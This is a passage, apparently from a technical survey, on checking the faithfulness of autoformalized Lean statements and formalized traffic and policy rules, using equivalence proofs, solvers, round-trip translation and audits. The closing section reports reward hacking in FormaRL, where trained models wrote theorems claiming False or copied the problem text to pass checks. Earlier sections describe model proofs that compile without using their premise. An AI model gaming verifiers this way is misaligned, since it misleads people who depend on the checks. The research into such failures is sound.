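Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on the 1,303 pairs in ProofNetVerif's test set that compile in their version of Lean. They report results under both the published labels and labels they had partly revised.

| Labels | Check | Accepted, equivalent | Accepted, not equivalent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (471 equivalent, 832 not) | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 51.4% |
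| | BEq+ | 230 | 8 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed (369 equivalent, 934 not) | SemantEq-Eval | 242 | 0 | 100% | 65.6% |
| | BEq+ | 228 | 10 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The change moved 102 pairs from "equivalent" to "not equivalent" and none the other way. A person made every decision, but in 88 cases the review began because the researchers' own programs had not accepted the pair. SemantEq-Eval's recall rose from 51.4% to 65.6% although it accepted no more pairs, only because it had rejected all 102 and they no longer counted against it. BEq+ gained almost as much, since it had accepted only 2 of the 102. The original labels for those two were wrong, as both translations state that a certain compact space is not locally compact.

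Other changes depend on what the label means. The published labels are based on comparing the translation with the English source, whereas Li and colleagues compare it with the reference. In an exercise from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook, the reference covers partially ordered sets, in which some elements may not be comparable. Four translations cover only linearly ordered sets, in which any two elements are comparable. Rudin's ordered sets are linear, so these translations are closer to the source than the reference is, but Li and colleagues label them wrong.

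The published labels are the fairer basis for comparison because SemantEq's developers had no part in them. The ranking is the same on these labels, with SemantEq-Eval making 12 more correct acceptances and 8 fewer false ones. The gain in recall is small, and the gain in precision matters mainly when false acceptances cause serious problems. Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance by SemantEq-Eval in the validation portion, where the program supplied an ordering that the goal did not contain.

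On a set of 407 equivalent pairs, 8.9 times as much computing time led to only three more acceptances. SemantEq-Eval takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop, but its mean is about 30 seconds, compared with 6 for BEq+. When each pair gets less than about 15 seconds, BEq+ accepts more of the equivalent pairs.

### Pairs chosen to deceive

Ordinary translation errors are an easy test, because the wrong statement is often false or hard to prove. Li and colleagues therefore assembled 100 harder non-equivalent pairs. Half come from ProofNetVerif and include all ten pairs that BEq+ had wrongly accepted. They constructed the other half, for example by adding an easily proved claim to a real statement or by pairing Lagrange's theorem with Cauchy's. They also switched off their own audits to see what each one contributes.

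| Check | Accepted of 50 from ProofNetVerif | Accepted of 50 constructed |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 10 | 44 |
| SemantEq-Eval | 0 | 0 |
| … without the relevance audit | 0 | 19 |
| … without proof-term grading | 0 | 8 |
| … without the explosion check | 2 | 1 |
| … without replay | 0 | 2 |
| … without all four | 2 | 33 |

The 54 false acceptances for BEq+ do not show how often it errs in practice, because the set contains its known errors and pairs designed to exploit its weakness. Yu and colleagues independently found the same weakness. They had GPT-5.6 Luna write pairs of unrelated provable statements, such as n + 0 = n for a number and s = s for a set, and kept 50 pairs after manual review. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them.

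### Proofs written by a language model

SemantEq-Eval misses equivalent pairs partly because it never constructs a new object or proves an intermediate fact of its own. A language model can do both, but it can also prove each theorem separately. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 511 pairs, which they later classified as 407 equivalent and 104 not equivalent, and asked for a proof in each direction. Each pair went through four differently worded prompts:

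- The *expedient* prompt asked for the shortest proof that compiles.
- The *unrestricted* prompt left the method open.
- The *faithful* prompt asked for proofs that derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement.
- The *rewrite* prompt added that the proof should consist of rewriting steps where possible.

The model's proofs compiled in both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under the expedient prompt and for 45 under the unrestricted prompt. Someone who checked only that the proofs compile would have accepted about two in five of these pairs as equivalent.

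A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, examines the model's proof terms and checks the role each library theorem plays in the proof. The proof may use an equation to rewrite the assumed statement but not to prove the goal directly. The assumed statement must contribute to every branch of the argument, and the proof may apply it only to objects that belong to the goal.

| Prompt | Certified of 407 equivalent pairs | Certified of 104 non-equivalent pairs |
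|---|---|---|
| Expedient | 309 | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 322 | 0 |
| Faithful | 330 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 329 | 0 |

SemantEq-Eval had certified 266 of the same 407 pairs, and BEq+ had certified 245. A stronger prover therefore raised recall, to 81.1%, under the same acceptance rules.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because 88 of the 104 pairs could not have appeared in the table as false acceptances. Those 88 are among the 102 relabelled pairs, and they came up for review because the programs had certified them in at most one direction. All 511 pairs were also originally labelled "equivalent", so the experiment did not run the audit on the 832 translations that people had judged wrong. The refused proofs are better evidence that the audit works as intended.

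In one proof, the assumption was that the centre of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centres, and the goal was that the two are equal as sets. GPT-5.6 Sol unpacked the assumption but never used it, and proved the goal with the library theorem that the sets are equal.

Another rejected proof derives Rudin's exercise for partially ordered sets from the version for linearly ordered sets. The exercise is to show that any lower bound x of a nonempty set is at most any upper bound y. In Lean the truth values are linearly ordered, with "p ≤ q" meaning that p implies q. The model applied the linear version to truth values, with "true" as the lower bound and the claim "x ≤ y" as the upper bound. So "true" implies x ≤ y, which proves the goal. The proof is valid, but it applies the assumed theorem to a set unrelated to the exercise.

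The audit can also be stricter than most readers would be. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for all functions on the positive real numbers that satisfy two conditions. The reference uses a type that contains only positive numbers, while the translation uses all real numbers and includes "f is positive" in the conditions that describe the solutions. The audit rejected every proof that derived the translation from the reference, because the translation also requires a proof that every solution is positive, which the reference expresses only through its type. Li and colleagues relabelled the pair as non-equivalent. When they made positivity a hypothesis of the translation, the audit certified both directions.

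### Checking a pair by hand

Anyone who compares two statements in Lean can apply the same ideas without special software:

1. Put both statements in one file, together with the definitions they use. If they define the same name differently, rename one.
2. Assume the first with `sorry` and prove the second. Then exchange them.
3. Run Lean's command that lists the unproved assumptions of a theorem. Since the assumed statement ends in `sorry`, the list must include it. If it doesn't, the proof never used the assumption.
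4. Delete the assumed statement and see how much of the proof breaks.
5. Look at each library theorem in the proof. It should translate one phrasing into another and not supply the mathematical content.

Step 3 alone isn't enough. The proof of version A from version C passes step 3 because the term still contains the unused `h`, but it fails step 4 because removing one line repairs the proof. The proof of version D from version A passes all the steps, because without A nothing in the proof shows that f has a maximum.

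### Measures of structural similarity

Other methods compare the form of two statements. GTED, a 2025 measure that Li and colleagues describe, converts each Lean statement into a tree of operators and finds the edits with the lowest total weight that turn one tree into the other. Some edits, such as renaming a bound variable, have less weight than others. The resulting score can show that a translation is nearly right, which a failed proof can't, but it doesn't prove equivalence. Small edits can change the meaning completely. Versions A and C mean different things although they differ only in the order of two quantifiers, while A and D mean the same despite having different hypotheses.

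Yu and colleagues' Structure-Aware Equivalence splits a theorem into variables, premises and conclusion. Two theorems are equivalent under this definition if, with a single matching of their variables, the premises can be proved equivalent in Lean and so can the conclusions, each without using the other part. Versions A and D pass because "compact" is provably the same as "closed and bounded" for sets of real numbers. Versions A and C fail because f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1 satisfies C's conclusion but not A's.

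For statements without premises, the rule compares the expressions on each side of the relation in one statement with those in the other. It matches x + y = z with y + x = z, but it doesn't match a < b with a + 1 < b + 1 over the real numbers.

Comparing premises and conclusions separately reduces the problem that any two provable statements are equivalent, but doesn't remove it. For example, "if n > 0 then n + 0 = n" and "if n > 0 then n · 1 = n" have the same premise, and their conclusions are provably equivalent because both hold for every n. The definition therefore counts the two theorems as equivalent.

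ACE, the program that applies the definition, certifies that two statements are equivalent, certifies that they are not, or reports that it could not decide. Before testing ACE on ProofNetVerif, Yu and colleagues reviewed the 1,127 usable pairs labeled "equivalent", using GPT-6 Astra to propose classifications and people to check them. They disputed 340 of these labels, most often because the conclusion or the mathematical domain had changed. The table gives the share of pairs that each check accepted.

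| Check | 787 undisputed equivalent pairs | 340 disputed pairs | 2,236 non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BEq+ | 60.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| LeanScorer, a model judge without a reference | 81.4% | 43.8% | 5.1% |

ACE is no better than the original BEq+ on ordinary pairs, but it does better on the 50 unrelated provable pairs, accepting none of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that a stronger prover makes BEq+ accept more wrong pairs without agreeing better with people. Their table supports the first claim but not the second, because GPT-5.6 Luna added 14 false acceptances among the non-equivalent pairs and about 64 correct ones among the undisputed equivalent pairs.

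The number of false acceptances also depends on the set-up. Yu and colleagues counted 2 for BEq+ among 2,236 non-equivalent pairs, while Li and colleagues counted 8 among 832 pairs from the same benchmark. Different versions of Lean or BEq+ may explain the difference.

### What a failed proof means

If the search finds no proof, the statements may still be equivalent. Liu and colleagues examined the 19 equivalent pairs that BEq had rejected. In 10, the language model had failed to find a proof that exists. For example, one version stated that f(x) = f(y) for all x and y, and the other stated that f equals some constant function. In the other 9, the two versions expressed the same idea with different Lean constructions, such as an infinite set of primes and an infinite type of primes.

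One of those 9 rejections appears to have been right. Both versions are meant to formalize the theorem that a ring is commutative if x³ = x for all its elements. The first concludes that xy = yx, and the second concludes `CommRing R`. BEq's proof failed because Lean could not identify the multiplication in `CommRing R` with the ring's own. The second version requires only some commutative ring structure on the set R, which every nonempty set has, so it holds without the hypothesis x³ = x. Yu and colleagues disputed the label of a nearly identical pair in ProofNetVerif for this reason, whereas Liu and colleagues treat the failed proof as a technicality.

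Under the changed labels, SemantEq-Eval rejected 1,061 pairs, of which 127 (12%) were equivalent. That share would be higher if most of the candidates were faithful.

A failed equivalence check is more informative if one direction succeeded. If Lean derives the translation from the reference but not the reverse, the translation is probably weaker, and the next step is to look for a case that separates the two. An example that satisfies only one of the conclusions, such as f(x) = x on the open interval, often explains the difference. Lean can also prove that the statements aren't equivalent, but only if one of them is false or the proof concerns their parts, because two true theorems are always logically equivalent.

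Two statements can be certified as non-equivalent and still mean the same thing. ACE certified about a third of the undisputed equivalent pairs as non-equivalent. In one pair, the reference assumes that x is nilpotent, and the translation assumes that some power of x is 0, which is the definition of nilpotent. ACE treated the exponent as an additional variable with no counterpart in the reference. Its "non-equivalent" verdict means that the two statements differ under Structure-Aware Equivalence, which is narrower than what readers mean by the same theorem.

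Lean has no general procedure for deciding whether two statements are equivalent, so some pairs will remain undecided whichever prover is used. A solver can often decide equivalence for the simpler formulas that express many written rules.

### A copied mistake passes

All these tests compare formal statements with each other, not with the source. Like the shadow checks, they therefore accept a translation that repeats an error in the reference, as happened with the false claim about `Group (ZMod n)`. They also reject a faithful translation when the reference is wrong.

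Until Poiroux and colleagues published corrections, 118 of ProofNet's 371 reference formalizations contained errors, so comparing against them penalized correct translations of nearly a third of the exercises. A formalizer trained to match such references would learn to repeat their errors.

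## Comparing formal rules with an automatic solver

Many written rules only combine yes-or-no facts with comparisons of numbers, such as a speed and a limit. For formulas this simple, a solver can usually decide whether two versions are equivalent without anyone writing a proof. It searches for a situation in which one version holds and the other doesn't.

### Searching for a difference

Suppose that the source is "no more than 70 mph unless passing" and that three translators encode it as follows:

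| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| P | speed ≤ 70, or passing |
| Q | if not passing, then speed ≤ 70 |
| R | if not passing, then speed < 70 |

To compare P with R, a user declares the two variables and asks for values on which the formulas differ. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for such solvers, the request is:

```
(declare-const speed Real)
(declare-const passing Bool)
(assert (not (=
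  (or (<= speed 70.0) passing)
  (=> (not passing) (< speed 70.0)))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver first treats "passing", "speed ≤ 70" and "speed < 70" as three separate claims, each true or false, and looks for combinations in which P and R differ. There are two, both with the car not passing. In one, the speed is at most 70 but not under 70, which is true only at exactly 70. In the other, the speed is under 70 but not at most 70, which is arithmetically impossible. The solver therefore returns `sat` (satisfiable) and prints a speed of 70 with passing false.

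P and Q contain only two basic claims, "passing" and "speed ≤ 70", and the formulas agree in all four combinations of true and false. The solver returns `unsat`, which means no values make one formula true and the other false. This result covers every possible speed, which no number of test instances could do.

A counterexample is useful to people who cannot read formulas. The one above describes a car that travels at exactly 70 mph and is not passing, and the two versions differ on whether it breaks the rule. A traffic officer can decide that from the source without seeing P or R. A failed proof in Lean does not provide such an example. But the counterexample shows only one difference, so the user has to correct it and run the comparison again.

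Solvers also largely avoid the problem that any two theorems are equivalent. Some drivers obey a traffic rule and others break it, so the rule is not a theorem. Two versions of a rule are equivalent only if they give the same result for every driver, so an unrelated rule fails the check. But a solver may return `unknown` instead of an answer, especially when formulas contain phrases such as "for every vehicle".

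### A shared vocabulary

If one translator writes `speed` and another writes `velocity`, the solver treats them as unrelated quantities and may report that the versions differ when the speed is 60 and the velocity is 80. Renaming solves this case, but translators can also choose different properties and relations. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* gives three formalizations of "Every student passed some exam". The first relates students to the exams they passed, the second has a single property "passed some exam", and the third records grades and requires that some grade was sufficient. All three are reasonable, but renaming can't turn one into another.

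The comparison also depends on background facts. The symbols "cube" and "tetrahedron" don't by themselves prevent an object from being both, so a solver may return such an object as a counterexample unless someone adds a rule against it.

The translators therefore need a common list of variables and their meanings before they start. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, prepared such lists for Texas traffic and wildlife law. They drafted each list by hand from a few rules, had a language model extend it, and edited the result, which came to nearly 200 predicates. One entry gives a vehicle's speed at a given time, and another records whether a vehicle is on a given roadway at a given time. They kept numerical limits out of the names so that the formula has to state the limit and the solver can compare it.

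The common list has two drawbacks. First, its errors and simplifications affect both versions equally, so the comparison does not expose them. In the wildlife list, for example, one yes-or-no predicate replaces the long list of protected species, so the comparison cannot reveal that a translator would have got a species wrong. Second, if the list lacks a concept that a rule needs, the translators may choose different substitutes, and the solver then reports a difference even if both understood the rule.

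### The round trip

A solver needs two versions to compare. Amrollahi and colleagues obtained the second from the first by a round trip:

1. A model formalizes the source.
2. The model translates the formula back into English without seeing the source.
3. The model formalizes the English text from step 2, without seeing the source or the first formula.
4. The solver Z3 compares the two formulas.

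The source plays no part after step 1. If steps 2 and 3 both preserve meaning, the two formulas always agree, even if the first one is wrong. This table follows three first formulas through the process:

| | Exception omitted | Wrong limit | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | speed ≤ 70 | speed < 70, or passing | speed ≤ 70, or passing |
| Back-translation | "Drive at no more than 70 mph." | "Drive at no more than 70 mph unless passing." | "Drive at no more than 70 mph." |
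| Second formula | speed ≤ 70 | speed ≤ 70, or passing | speed ≤ 70 |
| Solver | No difference | Differ at 70, not passing | Differ at 71, passing |

In the first column, the translator forgets the exception, and the omission passes because every later step works correctly. In the second, the back-translator mistakenly writes the usual form of the rule, which exposes the error. In the third, a mistake by the back-translator causes a false rejection.

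The round trip thus complements a direct comparison of the back-translation with the source. A reader can see that the first back-translation omits the exception, but the second matches the source exactly, and only the solver detects the error.

Agreement can still be indirect evidence that the first formula is faithful. Rules with confusing wording or nested exceptions are likely to cause errors at every step, so if a rule passes steps 2 and 3, the model probably also handled it well in step 1. The strength of this evidence has to be measured.

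### Agreement before and after repair

Amrollahi and colleagues ran the round trip on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas differed, they compared four ways to proceed:

- **No repair:** the first verdict stands.
- **Random step:** the system redoes one of the three translation steps, chosen at random, and every step after it.
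- **Start again:** the system repeats all three steps from the source.
- **Diagnosed step:** a model reads the source, both formulas and the back-translation, names the first step that changed the meaning and explains the error. The system redoes that step with the explanation, and then the later ones.

Each repair method had up to three rounds and stopped as soon as the formulas agreed. The table gives the number of rules whose formulas agreed at the end. GPT-5.2 never produced a usable formula for one wildlife rule, which leaves 76.

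| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 67 (44.7%) | 100 (66.7%) | 97 (64.7%) | 128 (85.3%) |
| Traffic, GPT | 92 (61.3%) | 118 (78.7%) | 127 (84.7%) | 124 (82.7%) |
| Wildlife, Claude | 48 (62.3%) | 60 (77.9%) | 63 (81.8%) | 66 (85.7%) |
| Wildlife, GPT | 51 (67.1%) | 59 (77.6%) | 65 (85.5%) | 60 (78.9%) |

Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, which placed the error in step 1 in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. This was largely because the prompt instructed it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the share for traffic rules in the first round of diagnoses fell from 84% to 9%. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the formulas agreed on 136 traffic rules and 72 wildlife rules, more than with any other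 method.

Two further runs gave similar counts, except that diagnosis no longer beat starting again for Claude on the wildlife rules. Across all runs in the table, there were 26 rules that at least one model failed to repair with any method. Some needed a concept missing from the vocabulary. Others combined several conditions with "and" and "or", made a limit depend on another quantity, or suspended a duty in certain cases. For rules that suspended a duty, the back-translator tended to restate the exception as a positive rule, and step 3 then encoded this with the opposite meaning.

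### Whether agreement predicts faithfulness

One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with their sources without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 formulas that had passed the round trip, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 3 had a minor error and 8 were faithful, so most of the rejections in this sample were false. The higher error rate among the failed formulas is weak evidence that the check detects errors, since a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

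A larger comparison used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model compared each rule with its back-translation, and a rule counted as having drifted in meaning if the model's scores classified the pair as "unrelated" or "contradiction". The middle row of the table totals these counts for the method of diagnosed steps.

| | Drifted, formulas agree | Drifted, formulas differ |
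|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 39 of 258 (15.1%) | 47 of 195 (24.1%) |
| After repair of diagnosed steps | 57 of 378 (15.1%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| All repair methods pooled | 16.2% of 1,275 | 28.7% of 310 |

The last row counts each rule up to seven times, once for each combination of model and method. In an earlier version, Amrollahi and colleagues reported 28.1% instead of 28.7% and left out seven results on which the solver had reached no verdict.

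Drift was more common when the formulas differed, for both models and both sets of rules, but the measure has serious weaknesses. Amrollahi and colleagues counted "unrelated" and "contradiction" as drift because only those two categories were clearly more common when the formulas differed, so part of the gap results from that choice. If every category except "equivalent" counted as drift, the pooled rates would be 57.6% and 61.6%.

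A forgotten exception or a stricter limit would most naturally be classed as "strengthened" or "weakened", which the measure ignores. Those categories were more common among agreeing rules (32.4%) than among the others (25.2%). The researchers attribute this partly to wordy back-translations, which the small model misclassifies as stricter rules. Such models are also known to be misled by shared vocabulary, so they may rate a back-translation that reuses the source's words as closer in meaning than it is. Because the model is not given the formulas, a mistake in the back-translation counts as drift even if the formula is faithful.

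### Whether repair weakens the evidence

Repairing until two versions agree makes agreement more common. It could also make agreement less informative, but the drift counts don't show that effect. After diagnosed repairs, 120 more rules had matching formulas, and 18 of those (15%) had drifted, the same rate as among rules whose formulas matched on the first attempt.

By the same counts, however, repair seems to have done little for faithfulness. It raised the number of agreeing rules from 258 to 378 of 453, but the total number that had drifted fell only from 86 to 80.

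One reason may be that many repairs never changed the first formula, which is the one people would use. Claude identified step 3 as the faulty step in 55% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 60% for wildlife rules. A repair of step 3 rewrites only the second formula, so it turns a failure into a pass without changing the first. That is appropriate if step 3 was at fault. A researcher marked the faulty step in 11 failed cases without seeing Claude's diagnosis, and they agreed on 7.

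The versions also become less independent, because the diagnosing model receives the first formula and its explanation goes to the model that rewrites the second. The prompt instructs the diagnosing model to mention only the texts on either side of the faulty step, but its explanation can still steer the second formula toward the first.

For these reasons, agreement after several repairs should count for less than agreement at the first attempt, at least until people have graded the same formulas before and after repair. A user can record how many repairs each rule needed and check the repaired rules against the source by some other method. Rules that depend on definitions elsewhere in the code also need to be checked separately, because this system formalized each rule on its own.

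### Code, comments and annotations

Besides code and a formal specification, a program often has a comment that describes in English what the code does. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks all three against each other. Dafny first verifies the code against its pre- and postconditions, which the paper calls annotations. GPT-4 then reconstructs the code from the annotations, the annotations from the comment, the comment from the annotations, the code from the comment, and the comment from the code. A program passes only if every reconstruction matches the original.

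The system compares annotations, code and comments in different ways. For annotations, it uses Dafny, which relies on a solver, to try to prove the old and new versions equivalent. For code, it runs both versions on five inputs. For comments, GPT-4 judges whether the two versions describe the same behavior.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook-level Dafny programs and four faulty variants of each. With one attempt per check, the system accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 faulty ones. With ten attempts per check, of which only one had to succeed, it accepted 52 correct programs and still no faulty ones. The researchers constructed the faults themselves, and such faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, as in tests of model judges.

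The individual checks were much weaker than the combination. In the 60 hardest variants, the comment and the specification had both been weakened and matched each other. After ten attempts, rebuilding the annotations from the comment exposed 30 of these variants, and rebuilding the comment from the annotations exposed only 4. The complete set of checks rejected all 60, partly because the code still did everything the original comment had required.

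Sun and colleagues say their system cannot detect an edge case that the code, comment and annotations all miss, though they expect this to be rare. The method also needs a comment that determines one correct output for each input, so it doesn't suit a function that may return any index at which a value occurs. For this and other reasons, 17 of 50 programs from an existing collection were out of scope. The system rejected 9 of the other 33, and 6 of those were wrong, mostly because a comment contradicted a precondition.

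### Geometry theorems

*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver to compare model translations of geometry theorems with references. The solver tests separately whether the reference implies the translation and whether the translation implies the reference. It also checks whether the translation contradicts itself. Among 67 of GPT-4's translations that were rejected, the solver proved only the first implication in 31 cases, only the second in 15, and neither in 21. When the solver proves one implication, a reviewer learns whether the rejected translation is probably too weak or too strong.

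People also assessed 86 translations. They judged all 16 that the solver had accepted to be correct, and found that 3 of the 70 it had rejected were equivalent.

These statements are theorems, so two unrelated ones could again be proved equivalent. Murphy and colleagues give the solver mainly rules about existing points, lines and circles, and few that construct new ones. This keeps the search manageable and should prevent the solver from proving most of the theorems outright. Even so, they found one translation that was provably equivalent to its reference but that a reader would not consider faithful.

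### Answers about company policies

Amazon sells a service that checks what chatbots say about company rules by formalizing each answer several times. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first turns a policy document into a list of variables and a set of formal rules. Several models then translate each chatbot answer into premises and a conclusion using those variables, and a solver compares their translations. If too few translations support a claim, the service shows two that conflict and a case that satisfies only one of them. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) similarly uses an equivalence check to score translations of questions and answers about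 policies.

The table gives results on the benchmark ConditionalQA-logic, with 1,131 valid answers and 558 others.

| Translations that must agree | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one translation made | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 6.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% |

Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of 317 correct ones. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for this setting. They define this as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the answers the service approved in this setting, about one in eighteen was wrong.

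The service formalizes the policy only once, so comparing translations of an answer can't reveal a mistake in the policy rules. To help the customer find such mistakes, it offers an English version of each rule, produced from fixed templates, and test cases that the solver generates from the rules.

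## Combining the checks and deciding how far to trust a statement

Few statements need every check. It makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and whose failures are easy to interpret, and to ask an expert only about what they leave unresolved. The table below is for someone with one Lean theorem and its source. Its effort estimates are rough and assume a statement of a few lines.

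| Step | Cost | Stop when | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instances and consequences | 10 to 30 minutes | A typical object meets all the hypotheses, no case refutes the statement, the conclusion fails where it should, and every claim in the source follows | Compare the failing case with the source, repair the statement and start again |
| 2. Blind back-translation | Two model calls and a few minutes' reading | Every phrase of the source has a counterpart in the translation, and vice versa | Find the passage in the Lean code. Repair the statement if it is wrong; otherwise repeat the translation |
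| 3. Second formalization from the source | One run of a different model, or an hour or two of a specialist's time | The second version compiles | Try another translator. A version that doesn't compile is no evidence against the original |
| 4. Equivalence proof | Seconds to minutes of computing, longer by hand | Both directions have proofs that break without the assumed statement, or the time limit runs out | Look for a case that separates the versions and decide from the source. If none turns up, go on to step 5 |
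| 5. Expert reading of the definitions | Minutes if they all come from the library, days for a large project | The reader has unfolded every project definition or has example lemmas for it | Correct the definition and recheck every theorem that uses it |

Testing comes first because the later steps work badly on a false or vacuous statement. A false statement implies everything, so one direction of the equivalence proof is trivial, and a contradictory hypothesis often reads well in English, so back-translation can miss it. Back-translation comes before the second formalization because it takes less work. It may also show that a word in the source has two readings. The person running the checks should note this but not tell the second translator.

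A repaired statement is a new statement and goes back to step 1. The old tests still apply, so rechecking is quick, but a model judge's approval is weaker evidence after each repair.

Someone who already has a trusted reference can skip step 3. For a program specification, step 1 needs wrong outputs as well as right ones. For a written rule, a solver can usually do step 4. Only the automated parts are practical for a training set with hundreds of thousands of statements. A theorem that others will build on is worth putting through all five steps.

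### Versions B and C in the sequence

Version B of the extreme value theorem omits the hypothesis that the set is nonempty, and version C swaps the quantifiers. The table covers the case where the second translator writes the faithful version A.

| Step | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instances | Fails at the empty set | No case refutes it, but its conclusion wrongly holds for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1 |
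| 2. Back-translation | Probably passes, because the source doesn't mention "nonempty" either | Fails if the translation is literal, passes if it is fluent |
| 3 and 4. Second version and proof | Fails, because A is true and B is false | Passes if the proof only has to compile, fails if someone audits it |
| 5. Expert reading | The reader may remember that Lean counts the empty set as compact | The reader can see the order of the quantifiers |

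In practice step 1 catches B, so the rest of B's column matters only if the tester forgets the empty set. In that case the back-translation is little help. C is harder to catch because it can pass any of the first four steps if that step is done carelessly.

### Which errors each check finds

The entries in the next table are judgements based on how the checks work and on the examples in earlier sections, not measured rates. "Likely" means a careful user would probably find the error.

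| Error | Instances and consequences | Literal back-translation | Second formalization | Audited proof against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | Likely, if the statement becomes false | Likely, if the source states the hypothesis | Likely, if the source states it | Likely |
| Added hypothesis | Only with a case that the hypothesis wrongly excludes | Likely | Likely | Likely |
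| Dropped part of the claim | Only with a consequence test | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Changed domain | Likely, at values such as 0 | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Swapped quantifiers | Likely, if someone tests the conclusion separately | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Wrong definition | Only with example lemmas | Only if the translator unfolds it | Only if the versions don't share it | Only if the reference doesn't share it |
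| Library convention | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Misread word in the source | Only if someone else writes the tests | Possible | Possible | Likely |

The last column looks best because it assumes a correct reference formalization, which a new theorem doesn't have. If a second formalization replaces the reference, the equivalence check can reveal only errors that the two translators did not share.

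Mohammad and Sheikh measured how often some of these checks catch errors, using errors they inserted mechanically. They tuned each method to reject 3% of faithful statements. Back-translation then caught 66% of the quantifier errors, 61% of the hypothesis errors and 40% of the errors in types. Trying to prove the statement and rejecting it if the attempt failed caught 46%, 62% and 18%. Real translation errors are probably harder to catch than the inserted ones.

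### What a second check adds

In the earlier calculation with two model judges, both accepted 489 of 1,000 statements, and 12 of those were unfaithful. If a further check misses half of all unfaithful statements and rejects 10% of faithful ones, its value depends on how many of those 12 it misses.

| | Unfaithful left | Faithful left | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the further check | 12 | 477 | 2.5% |
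| It catches all 12 | 0 | 429 | 0% |
| Its misses are independent of the judges' | 6 | 429 | 1.4% |
| It misses all 12 | 12 | 429 | 2.7% |

In the last row, the further check does slight harm because it removes 48 faithful statements and no unfaithful ones. A check's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine what it adds. The useful figure is the share of the existing check's mistakes that the new one repeats. A user can estimate this share by running the new check on unfaithful statements that the existing check accepted. Thirty such statements give an estimate accurate to within about 18 percentage points.

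Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same thing. A model that compares a statement with its source and a model that translates the statement back both rely partly on an expectation of what the theorem should be, so these two checks make a poor pair, especially if one model performs both. Similarly, a second formalization that uses the project's own definitions adds little to an equivalence proof that uses them too.

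Test instances and a literal back-translation are probably the pair of checks least likely to fail together, because they fail for different reasons. Lean evaluates the instances using its own conventions for subtraction and division, so the result doesn't depend on how familiar the theorem sounds. The faulty statements that instances miss are mostly true but too weak, and a literal translation shows the added hypothesis or missing equality case in plain words. Both checks can still fail if one model misreads the source and then both writes the tests and compares the translation with the source, so different people or models should do those two jobs.

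A model's comparison of a formal statement with its source also complements a Lean proof that the statement is equivalent to a reference. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 16,570 translations of library theorems. The model judge accepted 83.0%, the equivalence check BEq+ accepted 75.5%, and the two disagreed on 4,033 translations, or 24%. Two checks that accepted independently at random at those rates would disagree on 33%, so the verdicts were only loosely related. The figures don't show which verdicts were wrong. A rejection by BEq+ means only that its search found no proof of equivalence, although the paper treats it as proof that the statements differ.

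### When a check becomes a training signal

The calculations so far assume that the formalizer wasn't trained to pass the check, which is no longer true when a developer trains it on the check's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several candidates for each problem, the check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent. If the check accepts some kind of unfaithful statement that is easier to write than a faithful one, the model will learn to write that kind. Using the check to filter training data has a similar effect, because the model learns to imitate the statements that passed.

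Huang and colleagues showed this in *FormaRL* by removing parts of the reward. Their full reward is 1 if a statement compiles and the judge model, DeepSeek-V3, labels it consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise.

- Without the judge, the model learned to write a theorem with a suitable name whose entire claim is `False`. Every output compiled and none matched its problem.
- Without the compiler, the model learned to copy the English problem into its answer. The consistency check accepted 75% of these outputs, and almost none compiled.

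With both parts in place, the share of ProofNet exercises that passed both checks on the first attempt rose from 4% to 26%. But even the output that Huang and colleagues print as an example of the full reward is unfaithful. The exercise is to show that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The Lean version has "and" where it needs "if", so it assumes that every set of complex numbers is open. This assumption is false, which makes the theorem trivially true. The hypothesis about the imaginary part also rules nothing out, since it requires only that equal values have equal imaginary parts. Looking for one function that satisfies the hypotheses would have exposed the contradiction.

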